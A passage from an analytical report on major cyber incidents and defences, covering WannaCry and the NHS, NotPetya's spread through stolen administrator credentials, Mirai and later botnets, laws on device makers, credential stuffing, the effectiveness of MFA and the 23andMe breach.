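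NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had asked trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install the patch. The auditors also concluded that any organisation, patched or not, could have avoided infection by managing its internet-facing firewalls. As with Slammer, the service under attack had no good reason to be reachable from the internet. The worm also travelled over the broadband network that joins NHS sites, so one organisation's open connection endangered the others.

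Before the WannaCry attack, NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed. The inspections were voluntary, and NHS Digital had no power to make a trust fix what it found. Two regulators could order trusts to improve, but cyber security was not the main concern of either. The Department of Health did not know which trusts had acted on the alerts because it had no formal way to check.

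The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership. Infected trusts tended to be large, with 23 of the 34 employing more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain. Luck also mattered. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions, and NHS England believes this was because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before a researcher stopped it. The number of infected trusts is therefore a poor measure of how many were unprotected. Two days into the attack, 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches.

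### The kill switch and the conflicting counts

When it started on a new machine, WannaCry tried to contact a nonsensical web address. It stopped if it got an answer, and otherwise encrypted the files and went on spreading. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic, registered it about seven hours after the attack began.

Hutchins wrote in his blog post *How to accidentally stop a global cyber attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) that he did not at first understand what registering the address would do. He came to think that the check was a badly designed defence against researchers. Their test machines often answer every request a program makes, so a reply from a meaningless address would reveal that the worm was being studied. Researchers routinely register addresses they find in malicious software, so registering this one took less luck than the story suggests.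 Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argued that someone was bound to do it.

The kill switch could not recover files that the worm had already encrypted, as the NCSC pointed out in a statement quoted in eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains*. It also worked only on machines that could reach the address. Kryptos Logic suspected in *WannaCry* (2017) that some firewall operators and internet providers had blocked the address as malicious, which would have put the machines behind them in more danger.

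The same post explains why published victim counts differ so much. After the registration, the worm still broke into unpatched machines but then contacted the address and stopped. Kryptos Logic calls all of these machines infected, whether or not they lost any files. Its chief executive gave the US Congress further estimates a month after the outbreak, in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* (Neino, 2017).

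| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200,000 | Computers affected, in at least 100 countries | National Audit Office |
| 230,000 | Computers infected in the first seven hours or so | Halstead and Righetti |
| A few hundred thousand | Computers encrypted before the kill switch | Kryptos Logic, May 2017 |
| 1 to 2 million | Computers possibly affected before the kill switch | Neino, June 2017 |
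| 2 to 3 million | Computers the worm reached but did not encrypt | Kryptos Logic, May 2017 |
| 727,000 | Internet addresses of likely victims over two weeks | Kryptos Logic, May 2017 |
| 10 to 15 million, at least | Computers that the attempts blocked in one month could have hit | Neino, June 2017 |

The two figures for machines hit before the kill switch come from the same company, but one is several times the other, so the true number is uncertain. Counting internet addresses is a poor way to count machines, because a whole organisation can share one address. One organisation had its first infection on 18 May, and a week later it had contacted the kill switch almost 150,000 times. Kryptos Logic could say only that between 15,000 and 150,000 machines made those contacts.

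Each hour of delay would have let the worm infect many more machines. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours, more slowly than Code Red's. At that rate, the 230,000 infected machines would have become 737,000 after two hours and 24 million after eight. They consider the higher figures unrealistic because a worm's spread slows as it runs out of targets and people disconnect machines.

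The kill switch also hid the problem from the people who needed to fix it. In June, Neino told Congress that it had just blocked about 275,000 infection attempts in two days at a hospital on the US east coast, and that the hospital had very likely not noticed. Rescorla had found that some administrators patch only once an attack has begun, and the kill switch left them no visible damage to prompt them. WannaCry was still affecting thousands of computers more than two years after the outbreak, according to Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a report for the security firm Sophos.

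Estimates of WannaCry's cost are weak. For the NHS alone, Halstead and Righetti cite one estimate of £5.9 million, which covers only hospitals and specialist care, and another of £92 million from the Department of Health. They suggest a worldwide cost of $1 billion to $4 billion. They have little confidence in the lower figure, which extrapolates from the NHS. Their upper bound multiplies 230,000 infections by about $17,000 each, a figure taken from NotPetya, which did more damage per machine. If Neino's count of one to two million infected machines is right, the same calculation gives $17 billion to $34 billion.

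WannaCry differed from Blaster only in degree. Two baseline controls stopped it, a firewall and a patch that had been available for 59 days. Only an outside control, the registration of one web address, limited the harm it caused. That control was possible because the worm's creators had made a mistake, which defenders could not count on in the next worm.

### Why NotPetya reached patched machines

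NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It first spread from M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program. Microsoft found evidence that the program's updater had started some of the infections on the morning of 27 June. Customers' firewalls could do little to stop this because they had to let the updater through, and the customers had followed the guidance by keeping their software up to date.

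Microsoft found more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that encountered NotPetya, and infections in 64 other countries. Unlike WannaCry, the worm did not search the internet for victims. Hutchins told TechCentral that it spread only within local networks and had looked bigger at first because the update had gone to all of M.E.Doc's users. Companies outside Ukraine caught it mostly through their own internal networks. Halstead and Righetti report that Maersk, the Danish shipping group, had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation.

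On each machine it infected, NotPetya searched for credentials it could use on others. Windows keeps some credentials in memory while people are logged in, and NotPetya carried a tool to extract them, similar to Mimikatz, which a French researcher had published in 2011. NotPetya then used the stolen credentials to log in to neighbouring machines, copied itself to them, and started the copy with ordinary administration tools.

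Suppose a company has 100 fully patched laptops, and one support technician's account can administer all of them. The technician logs in to one laptop, which then receives the poisoned update. NotPetya takes the technician's credentials and logs in to the other 99. The patches make no difference, because the software is correctly accepting a valid login from an authorized account. A longer password would not help either, because the worm copies the password instead of guessing it. If the technician's account worked on only ten laptops, the worm could reach only those ten this way.

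NotPetya also carried EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, EternalRomance, but the March patch blocked both. Igal Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, described them as an optional step for when the other ways of spreading had failed. Microsoft said the patch protected machines against "this particular spreading mechanism". It advised installing the patch and also protecting administrators' credentials, for example by having administrators work from separate, secured machines.

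### What would have limited the damage

Maersk, whose vessels made up nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity according to a Columbia SIPA (2022) case study, had backups that fell far short of what the guidance intends. Its staff found copies of almost all their servers, three to seven days old. They found no copy of any of the 150 or so domain controllers, which determine which users may access which systems, according to Andy Greenberg's account in Wired, quoted in TimeMachineGo's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018). The domain controllers copied their data to one another, which protects against the failure of one of them but not against a worm that wipes them all.

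One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack, according to the trade blog Smarter MSP. The connection from Ghana was too slow to transmit it, and none of the local staff had a British visa. So an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the drive to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London, as Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) recounts from the same article. Maersk took ten days to rebuild its network, according to Privacy International's *Modest savings on security cost billions in remediation after NotPetya*.

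| Control | Against WannaCry | Against NotPetya | Baseline in 2017? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 patch | Prevented infection | Closed one route among several | Yes |
| Firewall facing the internet | Prevented infection from outside | Did not stop the poisoned update | Yes |
| Restricted administrator accounts | Little effect, since the exploit needed no login | Would have limited the main route | Yes, in Britain and Australia |
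| Network segmentation | Would have limited internal spread | Would have limited internal spread | Not in the short lists |
| Backups out of the network's reach | Would have sped up recovery | Would have sped up recovery | Partly |

The Australian and British lists both covered administrator rights, but mainly to keep ordinary staff from working with those rights. An organisation could do this and still have a support account with administrator access to every laptop, so following the guidance would have reduced NotPetya's spread but might not have stopped it.

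Neither Cyber Essentials nor the Essential Eight included network segmentation. For a company with offices in many countries, it was probably the most valuable protection against NotPetya, because it could have kept an infection in Ukraine from reaching Maersk's headquarters in Copenhagen. Backups were in the Essential Eight but not in Cyber Essentials. Maersk had backups, but it had no copy of its most important servers in a place the worm could not reach.

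### The cost and the verdict

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) estimates how NotPetya's damage spread from the companies it hit directly to their customers. As Halstead and Righetti summarise it, eight directly hit companies outside Ukraine reported losses of $1.8 billion, and their customers' revenue fell by about $7.3 billion compared with similar firms. The paper found that this spread amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold, and that customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

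The total of $9.1 billion could be too high, because rival companies picked up some of the lost sales and other sales were only delayed. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, even though about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti roughly adjust for these omissions and get $17 billion. Their other method, which starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, gives only $2.6 billion. They settle on a cost in the order of $10 billion. The number of infections is also uncertain, because their worldwide figure of about 664,000 is based on one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine, which is 40 times the number of machines that Microsoft counted there.

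If the split of losses between victims and customers is roughly right, the companies deciding whether to segment their networks bore only about a fifth of the loss, so they had less reason to pay for segmentation than if they had borne all of it.

NotPetya comes closer than any earlier worm to being a different kind of attack. A company that had installed every patch, used strong passwords and kept a strict firewall could still lose its network, whereas those measures would have defeated Code Red, Slammer and Blaster. However, the baseline also included limits on administrator accounts, which would have slowed NotPetya's spread by its main route.

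No identifiable control ended the NotPetya outbreak. The worm was built to spread within networks and had already done most of its damage there by the time the outbreak ended. No worm released since has been as costly, but NotPetya relied on logging in with stolen administrator credentials, a method that needs no rare exploit and that ransom gangs later used by hand.

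## Botnets, from spam senders to hijacked home devices

NotPetya destroyed the machines it infected, but botnet software normally leaves an infected machine working so that the botnet's operator can keep using it. The machine receives orders from a control server and acts against other people, for example by sending spam, trying stolen passwords on strangers' accounts, or helping to flood a website with traffic. Such a flood may take the website offline, while the owner of a hijacked camera used in the attack loses only a little bandwidth.

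The people who could prevent the harm are therefore rarely the ones who suffer it. An online shop may have installed every patch and given every employee MFA, but these controls don't stop a flood of traffic, because the attackers aren't trying to get in. The owner of a hijacked camera could have removed a tiny part of the flood by changing its password, but would gain almost nothing by doing so and seldom learns that anything is wrong.

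### Spam and the banks behind it

In the 2000s, botnets consisted mostly of Windows PCs, and many of their operators made money from spam. Mail providers block addresses that send too much of it, so spammers needed many addresses to send from. Researchers who took over part of the Storm botnet in 2008 counted about one sale for every 12.5 million messages. Spam could be profitable at that rate only because it cost almost nothing to send. *The Underground Economy of Spam*, a study based on access to many of the Cutwail botnet's control servers, estimated the cost of a campaign and described how spammers did business with one another.

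In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They followed the links in spam to shops selling pills, counterfeit watches and pirated software, and placed more than a hundred test orders. A shop that lost its web address could buy another cheaply within hours, but replacing its bank was harder. A few banks processed the card payments for 95% of the goods, and one bank in Azerbaijan handled more than 60% of the purchases.

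Visa and the owners of the copied brands later pressed such banks to drop these customers. One insider complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm" and that some sales programmes were lucky to get half of their payments through.

By Symantec's count, spam fell from about nine in ten emails in 2010 to just under half in mid-2015. The pressure on banks, the seizure of botnets and better filtering by mail providers all occurred in those years, and none of them required the owners of infected PCs to do anything. Criminals were also discovering ransomware, so nobody can attribute the decline to one cause.

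### Whether takedowns last

A takedown cuts the operator off from the infected machines, usually by seizing the control servers or redirecting the web addresses that the machines contact. It does not clean the machines, and an operator who is still free can build a new botnet.

In November 2008 internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company that housed control servers for several spam botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but returned to near its old level by the following spring. Microsoft and security firms disabled versions of the Kelihos botnet in 2011 and 2012, and each time a new version followed. In 2017 the US Justice Department dismantled a later version made up of tens of thousands of computers. Spanish police arrested the operator at about the same time, and Kelihos did not return.

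The Emotet botnet recovered from a large police operation. It began in 2014 as a program that stole bank logins, and its operators later turned it into a delivery service for other malware. They emailed infected Office documents, often as replies to real conversations, and sold access to the computers they infected to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. On 27 January 2021 police from eight countries took over Emotet's servers and sent the infected computers an update that removed the malware that April. By November Emotet was back, at first on machines that another botnet, TrickBot, already controlled.

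The infected documents relied on macros, and restricting macros had been part of Australia's Essential Eight since 2017. In 2022 Microsoft changed Office to block macros in files from the internet by default. Emotet's operators tried other file types, and their campaigns stopped in spring 2023. The timing suggests the new default did more lasting damage to Emotet than the police operation, although the operators may have had other reasons to stop.

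### Mirai and the factory-set password

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected home routers, security cameras and video recorders. Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed its first seven months from several independent sources in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017). They ran decoy devices to collect copies of the malware, examined 1,028 samples, and used records from companies that Mirai's operators had attacked. They also ran a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the orders it received.

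Researchers tracked the Mirai botnet mainly with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so the traffic that reaches them comes mostly from programs searching for targets. In Mirai's probes, a number that is normally random in each packet always matched the address being probed. The researchers would have expected about 86 such packets by chance in seven months, but they recorded 116.2 billion.

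These packets came from 55.4 million addresses, but home connections change address often. The researchers therefore counted the devices searching at the start of each hour, and their highest count was about 600,000. Counting addresses would have overestimated the botnet's size about ninetyfold.

An infected device tried random addresses until it found one that offered remote login. It then tried ten username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62 that included many factory settings. If all pairs were equally likely, one round of ten guesses would infect about one in six devices whose login was on the list, and four rounds would infect slightly more than half.

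Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. Its initial doubling time was 75 minutes, longer than Code Red's 37 minutes and Blaster's nine. Antonakakis and his co-authors suggest that weak hardware, password guessing or an overloaded installation server slowed it. The slow start did the operators little harm, because almost no owner noticed the infection. By September, 200,000 to 300,000 devices were active, making Mirai comparable in size to Srizbi, a spam botnet of 400,000 PCs that had once sent more than half of all botnet spam.

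The SANS list of June 2000 had already warned against default passwords, but SANS wrote it for administrators, and families buying cameras had never heard of it. On some devices, the owner could not change the password. Only manufacturers could have fixed the problem for everyone, by giving each device its own password or disabling remote login before sale.

Mirai's population peaked in late November, when a new variant exploited a flaw in home routers and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. The company quickly repaired its customers' routers with automatic updates. By the end of February 2017, only about 100,000 infected devices remained. Telefónica's network in Colombia, which had hosted more infected devices than any other, had lost 98.5% of them. The researchers take such sudden drops as a sign that some network operators intervened.

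### The attacks on Krebs and Dyn

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack uses many machines at once to send a target more traffic or requests than it can handle. On 21 September 2016 Mirai's operators attacked the website of Brian Krebs, an American journalist who writes about cybercrime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. That was 35 times the average size of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. Akamai, which had protected the site free of charge, stopped doing so, and Google took over through a programme for news sites.

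Nine days later someone published Mirai's source code. By February 2017 Antonakakis and colleagues could distinguish 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many competing operators. They counted 15,194 attacks in five months. About half of the victims were in the United States, while Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together accounted for 41.5% of the infected devices. Victims therefore had little way to get the owners of many of these devices to secure them.

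On 21 October 2016, attackers flooded Dyn, a company that translates its customers' web addresses into numerical ones. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter became hard to reach, although nobody had attacked their own servers. Researchers found that 71% of the roughly 107,000 attacking addresses belonged to devices that were also spreading the Mirai malware. The attack commands sent to the botnet named servers that Dyn ran for Sony's PlayStation, and the same botnet attacked other gaming services that day, so the operators were probably targeting PlayStation and hit the other sites by accident. Dyn's customers could have protected themselves only by paying a second company for the same service.

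### Filtering the traffic

Most victims of large floods of traffic now depend on companies that place their own networks in front of customers' websites and filter the traffic. Each bot's traffic goes to a nearby data centre, so no single place receives the whole flood, and software discards whatever matches the pattern of an attack. Neither Cyber Essentials nor the Essential Eight includes this control.

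Cloudflare (2026), one of the largest of these companies, offers unlimited protection for free and has 500 terabits per second (Tbps) of capacity in more than 330 cities. The largest attack it had disclosed by the end of 2025 reached 31.4 Tbps, about fifty times the flood against Krebs, and lasted 35 seconds (Security Affairs, *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*). As with Slammer, nobody could have responded by hand in time. Cloudflare's reports for 2026 mention no larger attack. Cloudflare's capacity is about sixteen times the size of that flood, but ordinary traffic shares the capacity and a flood does not spread evenly over the cities.

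Cloudflare's figures cover only its own successes, on sites that use its service. The company notes that an attack of 100 megabits per second, a three-hundred-thousandth of the record, can overwhelm an unprotected server or website. Filtering also doesn't help the networks that the floods come from. In *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026), the security company NetScout reports that some outgoing attacks above 1 Tbps disrupted operations. Internet providers with many infected customers may therefore now have their own reason to act.

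### Aisuru and Kimwolf

In August 2025 US prosecutors charged an Oregon man with running RapperBot. The botnet rented out attacks on victims in more than 80 countries, according to the Justice Department's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. Another botnet, Aisuru, quickly took its place, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. Operators compete for the same badly protected devices, and the earlier Mirai botnet removed rival malware from the ones it infected. When one botnet disappears, others can take over its devices. Cloudflare (2025) estimated that Aisuru had between one and four million devices, which gives little more than the order of magnitude.

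KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that in October 2025 Aisuru's operators used that botnet to start Kimwolf, which could reach devices behind a home router. A router normally blocks connections from outside, so Mirai could infect only devices exposed to the internet. Kimwolf got around this through residential proxies, services that let paying customers send their traffic through other people's home connections. Some of these services did not stop customers from contacting other devices in the same home.

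The security firm Synthient put the number of Kimwolf infections at more than two million. It found that two thirds of the infected devices were Android TV boxes with no login protection, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2 January 2026). Many of the newly infected boxes already had malware on them when people bought them, SecurityWeek reported. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* advises proxy companies to block access to home networks and owners to wipe or destroy infected boxes. The firm had warned eleven proxy companies in December, and one of the largest, IPIDEA, closed the security hole that month. Synthient's disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied its method.

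A router that blocked every connection from outside protected a household from Mirai, but not from Kimwolf if any device in the house ran one of the vulnerable proxy services. Requiring a login on the TV box would still have kept Kimwolf out, but only the manufacturer could add that control.

### After the takedown of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four had infected more than three million devices, and their operators and customers had ordered over 300,000 attacks. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested the alleged operator of Kimwolf on 20 May.

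The table shows how many attacks above 1 Tbps Cloudflare blocked before and after these events. The figures up to June are from SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026), and the last is from Cloudflare's third-quarter report (2026).

| Quarter | Attacks above 1 Tbps | Action against botnets |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 219 | None of the above |
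| January to March 2026 | 130 | Takedown on 19 March |
| April to June 2026 | 805 | Arrest on 20 May |
| July to September 2026 | 251 | None of the above |

Cloudflare suggests that the takedown may explain the fall in the third quarter, but the sixfold rise in the three months directly after the takedown makes it unlikely to be the only cause. Another police campaign, Operation PowerOFF, may have contributed. It targeted more than 75,000 users of services that sell attacks and closed 53 web domains. Cloudflare saw total attack traffic decline after an April peak.

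The count of 805 attacks may also be a poor measure of botnet size. Attackers can enlarge a flood by sending small requests to badly configured servers with the victim's address forged as the sender. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim. One version of this method rose by 580% in the second quarter and almost vanished in the third. If it produced many of the 805 attacks, the count is weak evidence of how many devices the botnets controlled.

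Evidence on the botnets themselves suggests that the takedown's effect was short-lived. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) found that only 9% of Aisuru's known control addresses were still active after the takedown, but within four months the reported infrastructure had grown to more than twice its earlier size. Nokia's researchers, whom Censys cites, saw Kimwolf break up into more than 20 competing botnets. In August 2026 alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it attributed to Mirai's descendants, about a fifth of all the network-level attack traffic it stopped that quarter.

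Companies' totals do not show whether attacks as a whole are increasing, because each company counts only the attacks its own systems detect. For the first half of 2026, Cloudflare counted 23.2 million network-level attacks and NetScout 9.1 million. The German firm Link11 recorded 42% fewer attacks on European organisations than before (Woollacott, 2026, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*). All three companies reported that the largest attacks grew in that half-year.

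### Laws on device makers

Since January 2020, California has required each connected device to have a unique password or make its owner set one before first use. Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since 29 April 2024. It also requires manufacturers to give a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. Companies that break the Act can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

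The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further but takes effect in stages. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and from 11 September 2026 manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are already using. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when products will need secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates, normally for at least five years.

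Infections have not visibly fallen. Mirai peaked at about 600,000 devices in 2016, and the four botnets of March 2026 had more than three million. The newer figure may include devices that were not infected at the same time. The number of botnet control servers rose by 24% in the second half of 2025, according to Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth*.

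These totals cannot show whether the British law works in Britain. Kimwolf's infections were concentrated in Vietnam, Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States. That Britain is not on this list proves little, because it was not among Mirai's ten worst-affected countries either, more than seven years before the ban. Testing the law would require comparing infection rates among devices sold in Britain before and after April 2024, and no such comparison is available.

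The ban has probably had only a small effect so far, because it addresses the weakness that Mirai used. Most of Kimwolf's devices had no password to guess, and some carried malware from the start. Antonakakis and his co-authors predicted in 2017 that random passwords would be only a first step, because attackers would turn to software flaws. They recommended closing remote access by default and updating devices automatically, which is closer to what the European law will require.

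The laws also apply mainly to new products. If households replaced a fifth of their devices every year and every new one were safe, 64% of the old devices would still be in use after two years and 51% after three. At that rate, even a European law that everyone obeyed from December 2027 would leave about half of the unsafe devices in use at the end of 2030. In the meantime, websites depend mainly on filtering, which has kept the damage low for those behind a large enough network but does not fix the infected devices.

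## Credential stuffing

Attackers use some of the hijacked devices in a botnet to test stolen passwords. In credential stuffing, an attacker takes usernames and passwords that leaked from one website and has a program try each pair on other websites. This works because people reuse passwords. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman et al., 2019) cites estimates that about a third of the passwords people type are exact copies of one they use elsewhere, and that the average person uses a favourite password on nine sites.

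Credential stuffing uses stolen passwords instead of guesses, so the program usually tries each account only once. This avoids the lockouts that many websites impose after several wrong passwords. A site can also limit the number of attempts from one internet address, so attackers often spread them over thousands of home connections.

### What a leaked list is worth

When attackers try leaked username and password pairs on a site unrelated to the leak, the success rate depends on how many people on the list have an account there and how many of those use the same password. Google has measured this password reuse for its own accounts. In *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*, Thomas, Li and colleagues gathered 1.9 billion leaked pairs from criminal markets in the year to March 2017 and found that 6.9% of such pairs still worked on Google accounts, sometimes years after the leak.

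If 10% of the people on the list shop there and 6.9% of those reuse the password, the program opens 6,900 accounts, a success rate of 0.69%. At the same reuse rate, a success rate of 0.1% would mean that only 1.4% of the people on the list are customers, and 2% would mean that 29% are. At the table's assumed cost of one dollar per thousand attempts, trying the whole list costs the attacker $1,000.

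| Success rate | Accounts opened | Cost per opened account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $1.00 |
| 0.69% | 6,900 | $0.14 |
| 2% | 20,000 | $0.05 |

The cost of an opened account is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. The attack is profitable when the average opened account is worth more than that, for example because it has a saved card or loyalty points. Even if attempts cost ten times as much, the highest cost in the table is $10 per account. The lowest success rate here is still 12,500 times the rate at which spam from the Storm botnet led to sales. The attacker can also try the same list of credentials on other sites without buying it again.

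In the same year, Google's researchers found 12.4 million potential victims of phishing, in which a fake login page collects the password, and 788,000 potential victims of programs that record keystrokes. Leaks supplied about 150 times as many passwords as phishing. People whose leaked password was still current were ten times as likely as a random user to have their account hijacked.

### Why strong passwords did not help

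The usual advice was to choose a long, complex password and change it regularly. Length and complexity protect against guessing, but if the accounting firm's bookkeeper uses the same twenty random characters for the shoe shop and for work email, a thief who steals them from the shop in readable form can log in to the email at the first attempt. A strong password helps against such a theft only if the shop stored its passwords in scrambled form, because the thief then has to work out the originals by trial and error.

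Changing a password regularly helps only if the user changes it on the site that the attacker tries. If the bookkeeper changes the shop password every three months but not the email password, the leaked password still opens the email account. Having to think up new passwords for dozens of sites every three months also gives people another reason to use the same one everywhere.

Using a different password for every account does protect against credential stuffing, and the FBI centre had recommended it since 2001. Few people followed this advice, since dozens of random passwords are too hard for most people to memorise. A website's operator can reject short passwords but cannot see which passwords customers use on other sites. Password managers generate and store passwords so that customers don't have to memorise them, but customers still have to install one.

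### Checking passwords against leaks

A website can find some reused passwords by comparing its customers' passwords with lists of leaked ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, has required this check since 2017. According to Rolling Thunder Security's comparison of the 2017 rules with the current ones, the minimum length for a password used on its own has risen from 8 characters to 15, and the advice against requiring a mix of character types has become a ban. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also forbid websites to make people change passwords on a schedule, but require a change when there is evidence that a password has been stolen.

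NIST designed its banned-password check to stop guessing. It reasons that websites already limit wrong guesses, so a very large list adds little. That is true when an attacker tries the most popular passwords on one account, but less true of stuffing, where the attacker may have a long, unusual password that leaked only once and would never appear on a short list. Checking a password only when the customer chooses it also misses later leaks, so the website has to repeat the check.

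Google first did this for its own users, and reported that it had used its research on stolen passwords to secure 67 million accounts before anyone abused them (Google, 2017). In 2019, Thomas and his co-authors offered the check for every other website through a free Chrome extension that warned people when they logged in with a leaked username and password.

The extension had to do this without telling Google the password. It turned the username and password into a scrambled value, a hash, and sent Google the first two bytes and an encrypted copy of the rest. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so Google's four billion leaked pairs fell into groups of about 61,000. Google sent back the whole group in a form that let the browser recognise only its own user's pair. Simpler services send a few characters of the password's hash. *Protocols for checking compromised credentials* (Li, Pal and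 colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker who sees those characters may need fewer guesses to find the password.

Almost 670,000 people installed the extension in its first four weeks and used it for 21 million logins. About 1.5% of those logins used a leaked username and password. Among the most visited sites, the share ranged from 0.2% on government sites to 6.3% on entertainment sites. Users changed the password after 26% of the warnings, dismissed another 26%, and did neither after the rest. The new password was nearly always at least as strong as the old one. The users were volunteers who had sought out a security tool, so the general public would probably change passwords less often. Warnings therefore remove about a quarter of the danger at best, unless the website forces users to change the password.

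### Login challenges and MFA

Google and other large providers also judge each login by its circumstances. If someone enters the right password from a new country or an unknown device, the website asks for further proof of identity. Users do not have to switch this on.

In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues examined how well login challenges stopped hijackers. They studied 300,000 login attempts by bots, 50,867 by phishers and 453 by attackers targeting a particular person. They counted an attempt as prevented if the attacker did not solve the challenge.

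| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Naming the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Naming the phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Naming the place of the last login | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

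Credential stuffing relies on bots, and even the weak questions stopped most of them. Phishers got past the questions far more often, because a fake page can ask for a phone number as well as a password. The bot results may overstate how well the challenges work, since some bots only test whether a password is valid and never try to answer. Over a month, Google's system as a whole blocked more than 99.99% of the bots' attempts.

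Login challenges also stop honest users. When the researchers showed random challenges to people on familiar devices, only 35% completed the phone prompt and 45% completed the text code. The real rates are probably higher because the experiment let people skip the challenge, and 97% of challenged users got into their accounts within a short time. Online shops may still hesitate to use challenges because a failed login can lose them a sale.

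MFA requires a second proof of identity whether or not the login looks suspicious. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, measured its effect on Microsoft's business accounts between April and September 2022. Microsoft can't know how many accounts were hijacked, because many victims change their password without telling anyone, so the study relied on a method epidemiologists use to count people who hide an illness or a habit.

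Specialists first reviewed a set of suspicious accounts and found 1,525 hijacked ones with MFA and 15,195 without. The researchers then estimated from a random sample what fraction of all hijacked accounts this review had caught. For accounts with MFA the fraction was about 2.6%, so the total was about 1,525 / 0.026, or 59,000. For accounts without MFA it was about 0.2%, which gives roughly 7 million. As shares of all accounts in each group, these are 0.0079% and 1.0071%. The reduction in risk is

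1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.22%

The reduction is still about 98.9% if both fractions are at the ends of their 95% intervals least favourable to MFA, although the estimate for accounts without MFA looks fragile because it multiplies the reviewed cases by more than 400. A more serious concern is that companies that turn on MFA may be more careful in other ways. The researchers also all worked for Microsoft, which sells the product.

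A second test in the same paper avoids much of that problem. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, the team found 7,861 that had MFA and where attackers had tried the password. Although every attacker had the correct password, MFA stopped 98.6% of them and failed on a little over a hundred accounts. Text messages failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's phone app in about 1%. The two best-known breaches with stolen passwords were not failures of MFA.

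### 23andMe and Snowflake

Between 29 April and 20 September 2023, an attacker used passwords leaked from other sites to enter 18,222 customer accounts at 23andMe, an American company that sells genetic tests. Each account could show the profiles of up to 5,000 genetic relatives, which let the attacker copy data on almost 7 million people, about 380 for each account entered. Customers with a unique password and MFA could still have their data copied because a distant cousin had reused a password.

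23andMe offered MFA but did not require it. According to *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its British counterpart, about 78% of customers had only a password, 0.2% used the MFA app, and 21.5% signed in through Google or Apple. 23andMe said the attacker had not entered any account in the last two groups. If these protections had made no difference, those groups would have made up nearly 4,000 of the 18,222 accounts the attacker entered.

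That comparison needs some caution, partly because customers who choose MFA may also reuse passwords less. 23andMe also initially excluded accounts with MFA or Google logins from its search for victims because it assumed nobody could have entered them, and it did not give the regulators its forensic report.

23andMe checked passwords against a list of the 20,000 most common ones. It also paid for a service that could compare them with 847 million leaked passwords, but had not turned that feature on. Signs of the attack appeared in July, when more than a million logins to one account crashed the site. In August, staff dismissed as a hoax a message from someone who claimed to have the data. The regulators think a proper investigation that month could have protected almost 5,000 accounts.

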